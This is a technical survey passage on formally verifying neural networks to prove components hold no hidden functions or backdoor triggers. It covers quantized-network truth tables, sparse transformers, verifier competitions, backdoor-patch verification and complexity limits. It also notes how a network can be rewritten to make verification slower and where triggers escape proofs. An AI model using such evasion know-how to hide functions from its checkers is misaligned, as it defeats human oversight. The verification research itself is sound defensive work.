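Complete tables also reveal side effects that a sample of text would miss. Suppose a head helps complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending to "keep" and raising both "mind" and "bay". The output-value table does not depend on whether the latest word is "in" or "at", so the head also raises "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at". Few real texts would show this.

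In later layers, such as that of the copy suppression head L10H7, the vectors already mix information from many tokens, so a table of single tokens no longer covers every input a component can receive.

### Networks with fewer possible values

Quantization reduces the number of possible inputs by rounding a network's numbers to a small set of values. *LogicNets* (2020) uses the fact that a neuron with quantized inputs and outputs is equivalent to a truth table, a list of its output for every input. The table grows with the total number of input bits. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) gives 64 rows for 6 bits and 1,048,576 rows for 20 bits.

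A complete table of a component's inputs and outputs can also be used to work out what the component does. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) limits each filter in a network to nine binary inputs, so its table has at most 512 rows. A standard algorithm then converts the table into an equivalent logical formula, which accounts for all of the filter's behavior. If the formula is short, a person can read it and understand what the filter does.

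Rounding the inputs to the whole network is often more useful than rounding those to one component. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied this to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They added a first layer that rounds each measurement to a grid: 32 distances, 41 angles to the other aircraft, 41 headings, and four speeds for each aircraft. That makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. The larger of their two networks had seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, and one processor core ran it on every possible input in 0.87 seconds. A verifier designed for continuous inputs took 171 seconds to check a single safety property of the same network.

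Because the rounding comes first, it also solves the reachable-set problem. Every neuron after that layer receives at most 860,672 combinations of inputs, and a single pass through the grid lists them all. Jia and Rinard also point out that the check can run on the same software as the aircraft, so it accounts for that software's rounding errors. The approach suits systems that take only a few measurements as input. Even an image of 784 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check.

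For binarized networks, in which weights and activations are +1 or −1, a program can cover every possible input without listing them all. Each neuron's output depends only on whether at least k of its n inputs have the value that pushes its output towards +1. The program only has to track how many inputs have matched so far, so it can merge all partial inputs with the same count. The result is a binary decision diagram, a chart in which each node tests one bit and each path ends in yes or no. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the diagram for one neuron needs only on the order of k × (n − k) nodes. For 784 inputs, that is at most about 154,000 nodes, compared with 10²³⁶ rows in a full table.

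The extra neuron in the 40-bit component is an extreme case of such a check, because it activates only if all 40 bits match the key. Its diagram is a chain of 40 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit, and only one path through them activates the neuron. Anyone who can read the weights can therefore prove that there is exactly one trigger without running the component on all 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

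Zhang and colleagues combine the diagrams of single neurons into one for the whole network and use it to count how many inputs in a region violate a property. A count of zero proves that the property holds for every input in the region. Their tool handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs.

Larger networks may need an estimate of the count. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, compute one that is within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability. An estimate within that factor cannot be zero if even one trigger exists, so an estimate of zero rules out every trigger, apart from the chosen chance of error. Their tool answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours each, on networks of 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. In networks with planted triggers, they found that the attack's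 success rate on test images could differ significantly from its rate over all inputs containing the trigger.

Quantization makes the domain finite, but it does not make every network easy to check. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification remains NP-complete at a fixed precision, as it is for networks with exact rational weights, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A proof that a component has no hidden function must also be about the quantized network itself, because ignoring its rounding can lead to wrong conclusions, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) warn in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

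### Sparse transformers

Giving each component fewer numbers to read also shrinks the domain. A neuron that reads four 16-bit numbers still has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to check. If the numbers are 8-bit, it has 4.3 billion, and checking them all takes about four seconds.

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers and learned to predict Python code, using a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed everything a model did not need for the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss.

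One circuit determines whether the network closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are not part of the explanation. A proof that the circuit has no hidden function would have to cover those 32 as well. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

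A second circuit shows how understanding a mechanism can help researchers find a trigger. The circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average. The full model did close nested lists wrongly when they were long enough, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

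The removal step can produce a circuit that does not match the original network. The forum article *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the method on sentences about people. It produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. In another test, the circuits were found using sentences about two people of different genders. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost never did. The article set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average, which may be more faithful, according to the article. Either way, a proof about the reduced circuit does not automatically apply to the network it came from.

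Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ones.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs are real numbers, so nobody can list them all. But each ReLU is either on or off, and within any region of inputs where none of them switches, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. One can therefore check each region instead of each input.

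The smallest model in the family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to choose the smaller one. ARC gives a set of handmade weights for which the proof takes a few lines. After the first number, the two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for choosing x₁ minus the score for choosing x₀ is then 2(x₀ − x₁). This is positive exactly when x₁ is smaller, so the model is right for every pair of different real numbers.

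The trained version of the same model is wrong on about one input in 13,000. Multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor never changes its choice, so only their ratio and signs matter. ARC therefore had to check only six regions to find where the errors are and how often they occur. The model is always right in four of them. In the other two, the weights it gives to x₀ and x₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it chooses wrongly in a thin wedge where the two numbers are almost the same.

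The number of regions grows quickly with the size of the model. Two neurons over two steps have at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns of on and off. The next model ARC studied has 32 parameters and four neurons and reads three numbers, so it has up to 4,096 patterns. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and believes it more or less fully understands this model. The third model has 432 parameters and 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so it has up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) patterns.

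ARC has only partially explained the 432-parameter model, which is right 95.3% of the time. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and a few others compute similar maximums. Most of the remaining neurons have many connections and no clear role. Even for the neurons with a role, ARC has not worked out the size of the remainders, which are the differences between the approximations and what the neurons actually compute. ARC's current goal is to use the weights to estimate the model's average accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. It would consider that a major breakthrough.

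## Proving bounds over continuous inputs with verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network for every input in a region. ARC's 432-parameter model has up to 10⁴⁸ patterns of active and inactive neurons, too many to examine one at a time, so a verifier computes bounds that hold for many patterns at once and separates them only where the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

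A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden output. For example, the region could be every image whose pixels all lie within 1/255 of those in a given photograph of a stop sign, and the forbidden output could be any result in which another class scores higher than "stop sign". The verifier may prove that no input in the region produces the forbidden output, return an input that does (a counterexample), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time.

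### From intervals to case splits

Suppose a component with inputs a and b, both between 0 and 1, computes ReLU(a − b), and its role is also ReLU(a − b). The remainder is

h = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − b)

This is obviously 0, but a verifier starts with two separate neurons and has to prove it.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for every number in the network. Here a − b lies in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1], and the method bounds their difference to [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but useless, since it allows a remainder as large as the component's largest possible output. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons receive the same a − b, so it includes the impossible case in which the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

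A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. Write z for a − b. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two ends, and on or above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. An upper bound on h takes the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

h ≤ (z + 1)/2 − αz = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)z

With a slope of 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With a slope of 1/2, z cancels and h ≤ 1/2. Swapping the neurons gives h ≥ −1/2 by the same argument. No other lines give tighter bounds, because at z = 0 any line above the graph is at least 1/2 and any line below it is at most 0.

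To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits the problem on the sign of a − b. If a ≥ b, both neurons output exactly a − b, so the difference is 0. If a < b, both output 0, so the difference is again 0. The two cases cover every input, so h is 0 everywhere.

This procedure of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign across the region needs no split, because it is linear there. With u neurons that can switch, the verifier may need 2ᵘ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. In practice, a verifier discards each case as soon as the bounds for that case exclude the forbidden output, often after a few splits.

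Some verifiers split the input region instead, which works well when there are few inputs. In the example, the verifier cuts the square of possible (a, b) values into smaller squares. Only the squares along the diagonal, where a = b, remain undecided, and for a square of side s the relaxation gives a bound of s/2. Halving the sides six times leaves 64 such squares with a bound of 1/128. That is enough for a tolerance of 0.01, but no number of halvings proves that the remainder is exactly 0.

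The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It adjusts the slopes α step by step to tighten the bounds. It uses a second set of numbers, β, to include the condition from each split, such as a ≥ b, in the rest of the calculation. It adds further constraints to rule out impossible combinations, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics card.

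The difficulty of proving a property depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cites work showing that networks can approximate a function in a form that can be verified with simple intervals, but notes that constructing such a network probably takes exponential effort. Making a network harder to verify takes less effort. A program called Relusplitter does this by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which more neurons can switch sign. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 questions in the Relusplitter set, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94. Someone with a function to hide could rewrite a network in the same way to make verification slower.

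### The 40-bit key

The component with the 40-bit key fails verification, as it should. Its remainder is

r(x) = ReLU( Σ (2kᵢ − 1)xᵢ − (|k| − 1) )

If every xᵢ ranges from 0 to 1, each term in the sum is at most 1 where the key has a 1 and at most 0 where it has a 0. The sum is therefore at most |k|, so the input to the ReLU and the remainder are both at most 1. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds here because each xᵢ appears only once.

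The verifier can prove a tolerance of 1 but nothing smaller. Only the key reaches this bound, so the calculation also identifies the trigger.

Finding the trigger is this easy only because one neuron checks the whole key. A set of problems in the 2026 competition, called SAT ReLU, spreads the condition over many neurons. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, and produces the forbidden output only on an input that makes the formula true. Such an input exists for 50 of the networks. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems. Two others, NNV and n2v, found such an input for all 50 but could not prove that any of the other 50 networks had none.

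### Comparing a component with its role

To check whether a component f matches its role g to within δ, one can build a single network that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. The forbidden output is then any difference above δ or below −δ. The example h is a query of this kind. This method requires the role to be a formula or another network.

The query also needs a region for the component's inputs. The easiest choice is a separate range for each input, but this can cause false alarms, such as the four-bit key 1011 in the network that never sets x₃ and x₄ to 1 together. Adding the condition x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1 removes this one. The input to the extra neuron's ReLU, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2, is then at most 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the remainder is always 0.

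Researchers rarely know such conditions in advance. They can instead include the earlier layers in the query, run them once, and pass the result to both the component and its role. The region then consists of inputs to the whole network, so the component receives only values in its reachable set. But the verifier has to analyse more layers, and each one can loosen the bounds.

Until recently, users had to merge the networks by hand because VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, could describe only one network per query. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, supports several networks in one query, or several uses of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the problems written in the new format.

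### Circuits with a proof of agreement

Hadad and colleagues use such queries to find image-model circuits whose outputs stay within δ of the full network's across small regions of inputs. The remainder here is the effect of everything outside the circuit.

In the siamese encoding, the verifier runs the full network and the circuit side by side on the same image and compares their scores for the correct class. The parts outside the circuit have a constant activation, usually 0. A circuit that passes this comparison for every image in the chosen regions is input-robust.

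Setting the activations outside a circuit to 0 is arbitrary, and the network may never produce those values. Patching-robust circuits must instead work with a range of activations that the network does produce. The circuit runs on a sample image x, while the parts outside it take their activations from the original network's run on an image z. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every z in the region, its output stays within δ of the network's normal output on x. This extends activation patching from a sample of images to a whole region.

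The search for a circuit starts with the full network. It tries to remove one part at a time, and makes each removal permanent only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches. The result should be small, but there are several ways to define "minimal". Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six parts and two binary inputs. The parts compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

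where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so its output is x₂.

| Notion | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | All six parts: v₁ is essential, v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | v₂ and v₄ |
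| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is larger than necessary, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which matches on its own. The paper gives v₁ to v₅ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.

The same problem can stop the search too early. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing either ReLU alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. If adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match, the search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

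Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when a circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, under two assumptions. The region for patching has to contain the region for inputs, and the network has to be able to produce any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region. The second assumption is demanding, and it fails in the earlier example of a component whose two inputs are never both positive, because mixing activations from two runs can make both positive.

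Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes more work. Under the same condition, the method searches for groups of parts whose removal breaks the match. Every matching circuit must contain at least one part from each such group, so the smallest set with a part from every group is the smallest matching circuit. If only some of the groups are known, the method still gives a lower bound on the circuit's size.

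The experiments used four small networks from earlier verification research. For each circuit, the researchers usually took three images of one class and a small region around each. They compared the verified search with an ordinary one that checked the match only on the images themselves.

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts kept, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that match across the regions | Parts kept, verified search | Time per verified circuit |
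|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits match across their regions. They are only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, but the ordinary search took less than half a second. The patching experiments gave a similar result, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits from standard patching methods passing the stricter test.

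The regions in these experiments are small. In the digit network, each input could change by 0.01. When the researchers raised this to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 34 neurons. So for larger regions, the only circuit that provably matches may be almost the entire network, and a circuit that large explains little.

If a circuit is input-robust, replacing all the parts left out of it with their constants changes the correct class's score by at most δ anywhere in the regions. For the digits δ was 2, which is not negligible, because a change of 2 changes the odds of the correct class by a factor of e², or about 7.4, if the other scores stay the same. The proof doesn't cover images outside the regions, where the omitted parts could do anything.

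It also does not show that each omitted part does nothing on its own. In the XOR example, the circuit of v₂ and v₄ leaves out v₁, which computes the network's entire output by itself. The omitted parts have no combined effect because v₁, v₃ and v₅ cancel out.

This test also can't detect a hidden function inside the circuit. The circuit and the full network would both contain it, so its effect would cancel out when the verifier subtracts one output from the other. Ruling it out requires comparing the circuit with an independent statement of what the circuit is supposed to do.

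### Ruling out a patch that works on most images

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) was an early attempt to verify the absence of backdoors directly. The trigger is a rectangular patch, 3 by 3 pixels in the experiments, that replaces the same pixels in every image. The attacker chooses the patch, its position and a target label. The success rate θ is the share of test images with the patch that the network assigns to the target label. The aim is to show that no patch of that size achieves a given success rate.

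The method relies on the requirement that one patch work on many images. Pham and Sun draw K images at random and check whether any single patch could succeed on all of them. For each position, they treat the patch's nine pixels as unknowns and leave the rest of each image unchanged. They then propagate linear bounds through the network, a form of abstract interpretation, to get the conditions that a successful patch would have to meet on each image. If the conditions from the K images contradict each other at every position, no patch works on all K.

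Repeated sampling extends the result to the whole test set. If a patch had a success rate of 0.9, it would work on all of K = 5 random images with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At most 41% of such groups could then be safe, meaning that no single patch works on all five images. The method draws groups of five until there is enough evidence that the true share of safe groups is higher than 41%.

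In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons, this took 95 rounds for target label 0. That is the fewest rounds the statistical test allows at its chosen error rates of 1%, so all 95 groups must have been safe. Label 2 needed the most rounds, 188, and the test's formula implies that the method could not rule out a patch in 55 of those rounds. The test needs many rounds because it has to distinguish a safe share of about 42% from one of about 40%. If a patch with a success rate of 0.9 existed, the chance of even six safe groups in a row would be below 1%.

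Each safe group comes with a proof, but the conclusion about the test set is statistical and carries a small chance of error. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, the method ruled out backdoors for all ten labels in three of six networks, and for nine labels in a fourth. The largest of these had five hidden layers of 50 neurons. On average, each label took between half an hour and eight hours. In another network, trained on clean data, the method found two patches with success rates of at least 80%, much like the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found.

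Pham and Sun exclude triggers that change from image to image, such as a realistic reflection laid over a photograph. Ruling out all of those would require proving that no small change to any image alters its label, which is much harder. A trigger that blends into the image instead of replacing pixels would need a modified query. The method covers a trigger with an irregular shape only if it fits inside the rectangle, and a large rectangle makes the bounds too loose for the verifier to reach an answer. The method would also miss the 40-bit key, because that key works on one input and has no success rate across many.

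General-purpose tools have since gained some of what this method needs. Its central query runs one network on several images that share the same unknown pixels, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express queries that use one network several times. Verifiers have also become better at finding deliberately hidden violations. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in the 2026 competition, includes counterexamples designed to escape the usual search, which follows the slope of the network's output. A simple tool that relies on that search found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45, though the organisers counted one of its other answers as incorrect.

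### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best comparison of current verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a single graphics card, usually with a time limit of a few minutes or less per problem. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

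These totals combine very different networks and regions.

| Problem set | Parameters | Input region | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 solved |
| Safety checks for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states of a system with two to six variables | 12 of 12 solved |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 solved |
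| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 36 of 45 solved, all by counterexample |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | At least 117 of 200 proved |

Verifiers have improved considerably on the smaller networks. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

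The number of inputs that can vary often matters more than the number of parameters. One set of 21 problems includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary, and the best tools solved 20 of the problems. When the region covers everything a network can receive, as in the control systems, the network has only a few inputs.

For image models, the region is tiny compared with the set of all images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If each number can change by up to 2/255, it has five possible values, so the region contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, too many to check one by one. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. The proof can hold even if the model has a hidden function whose trigger lies outside the region.

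Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies and normalizes numbers that all depend on the input. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, while GPT-2 small has 12. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalization with a simpler operation that is fixed once training ends. The figure of 117 in the table is a minimum. α,β-CROWN proved 207 of the 290 problems in three sets combined, and the two sets without transformers contain only 90, so at least 117 of the proved problems involved transformers.

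The competition's text problems don't include a large language model in the query. In the safeNLP set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that reads 30 numbers and has 128 hidden neurons. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples, some of which may not correspond to any sentence. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026), which works towards verifying large GPT models.

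A verifier that uses a sound method can still give wrong answers because of programming mistakes or rounding. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates bounds from samples instead of proving them, had two incorrect answers on the image generators. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof along with its answer.

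Verifiers still can't finish some proofs, even for networks trained to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14% for one classifier. The best CIFAR-10 model for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 84% of the original test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change.

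## Why no fast checker works for every network

No program can quickly decide, for every network, whether a component has a hidden function, unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Better verifiers will still finish some of the proofs that α,β-CROWN could not.

The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about objects that can be arbitrarily large. A question is in the class P if some efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm always answers it. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does this component have a trigger?" is in NP, because running the component on a trigger proves that the answer is "yes". "Is this component free of triggers?" is in coNP, the class of questions where every "no" has such a proof but a "yes" may not.

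Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying every group. This is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

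### Turning a formula into a component

Another NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true. It stays NP-complete when the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, all of which must hold. For example:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

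c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
c₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Now take a component with the role "output x₁" that computes

f(x) = x₁ + ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

The remainder is 1 if all three clauses are true and 0 if any is false. The input 0101 satisfies the formula, so it is a trigger, while 0000 is not, because it makes the first clause false. Each clause rules out two of the 16 inputs and no two clauses rule out the same one, so this component has ten triggers. Longer formulas can have a single trigger or none. The eight possible clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃ together rule out every input, so a component built from all eight has a remainder of 0 on every string of bits.

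If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the construction needs a correction. When every input is ½, all the clause neurons output 0, so the remainder is 1 even if the formula has no solution. The remedy is to subtract each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which two more neurons can compute:

dᵢ = ½ − ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(½ − xᵢ)
r(x) = ReLU(1 − Σ cⱼ − Σ dᵢ)

A solution of the formula still gives a remainder of 1. If there is no solution, rounding each input to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false. Rounding moves each input by dᵢ, so at the original inputs that clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − Σ dᵢ. The sum of the clause neurons' outputs and the sum of the dᵢ therefore add up to at least 1, and the remainder is 0 everywhere.

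The translation is fast because a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m + 1 ReLUs, or 12 in the example. A program that could quickly find a trigger in any component would therefore quickly solve satisfiability, and one that could quickly prove that a component has no trigger would quickly solve unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete. Even a checker that only reports whether a trigger exists could be used to find one, by fixing x₁ to 0 or 1, running the checker again, and repeating this for the other inputs. The problem is just as hard with any tolerance below 1, because the largest remainder is always exactly 0 or 1.

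### The original proof and its repair

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and argued that the problem it addresses is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in the proof. They extended their repair in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The construction above adapts Sälzer and Lange's.

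One gap was that a small network in the original proof, meant to accept only values near 0 or 1, also accepts ½. The other gap was in the argument for membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the trigger itself as the short proof, but a trigger made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, finds a matching trigger in polynomial time or shows that there is none. Their argument also implies that if any trigger exists, one with a short description exists.

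Checking is fast for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have. Twenty ReLUs have at most about a million on-off patterns, and each can be checked with one linear program. But Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. It also remains NP-hard when every ReLU reads a single input, provided that the network also has purely linear units, so sparse connections alone don't guarantee an easy check.

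### Transformers and texts of any length

For some kinds of transformer, no checker works for every network, however long it runs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given encoder output 1. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a whole text and gives one output. If a component adds the encoder's output to the output of its normal role, the component has a trigger exactly when such a text exists.

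If the text can be any length, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder, even with unlimited time. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle. A text lists tiles in rows, and the encoder accepts it only if neighbouring tiles match and the puzzle's other conditions hold. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution of some size exists. A program that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find a trigger if one exists, but will otherwise run forever.

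| Restriction on the encoder or its input | Difficulty of deciding whether a trigger exists |
|---|---|
| None, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Texts of at most n tokens, where n counts towards the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Texts of at most n tokens, where only the digits of n count | NEXPTIME-complete |
| A fixed number of bits for every value, texts of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

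NEXPTIME is like NP except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. The second and third rows differ because a length limit written in a few digits can allow a very long text. A limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write. The last row is decidable because an encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only finitely many positions, so its position signals must eventually repeat. The NEXPTIME results don't depend on P ≠ NP, since theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

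Undecidability doesn't apply to a model with a maximum input length, such as GPT-2 with its limit of 1,024 tokens, because a program could in principle try every text up to that length. The result is also about encoders as a class, so it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular network. For example, the proof for the DNA-reading network with three reachable states covers sequences of every length. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their theorem allows for incomplete methods.

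### Finding and checking circuits

A researcher who wants to explain a network has to find a circuit before proving anything about it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard such tasks are in multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of ordinary neurons and are also parts of transformers. They distinguish local questions, about given inputs, from global ones, about every possible input.

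| Task | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited set of neurons that controls the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any few neurons from a given group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
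| Find a quasi-minimal circuit that reproduces the output alone | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that fire on one list of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Open |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of questions of the form "is there a circuit that matches for every input?" Theorists believe it is harder than NP because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every input, which is a coNP problem. Researchers can translate an NP-complete task into satisfiability and use existing solvers, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that they can't do this for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete task.

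A quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of the four kinds that Hadad and colleagues compare, needs only one neuron known to be essential. It is quick to find because neurons can be removed in a fixed order until none are left. If the full network gives the right output and the network with no neurons does not, the output must become wrong at some step, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to the circuit just before it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a step among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs. The rest of the circuit may be superfluous, and the circuit is only guaranteed to match the full network on the inputs tested. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated searches, which remove one part at a time, often produce circuits of this kind. That would explain why those circuits can look faithful on a dataset but fail on other inputs.

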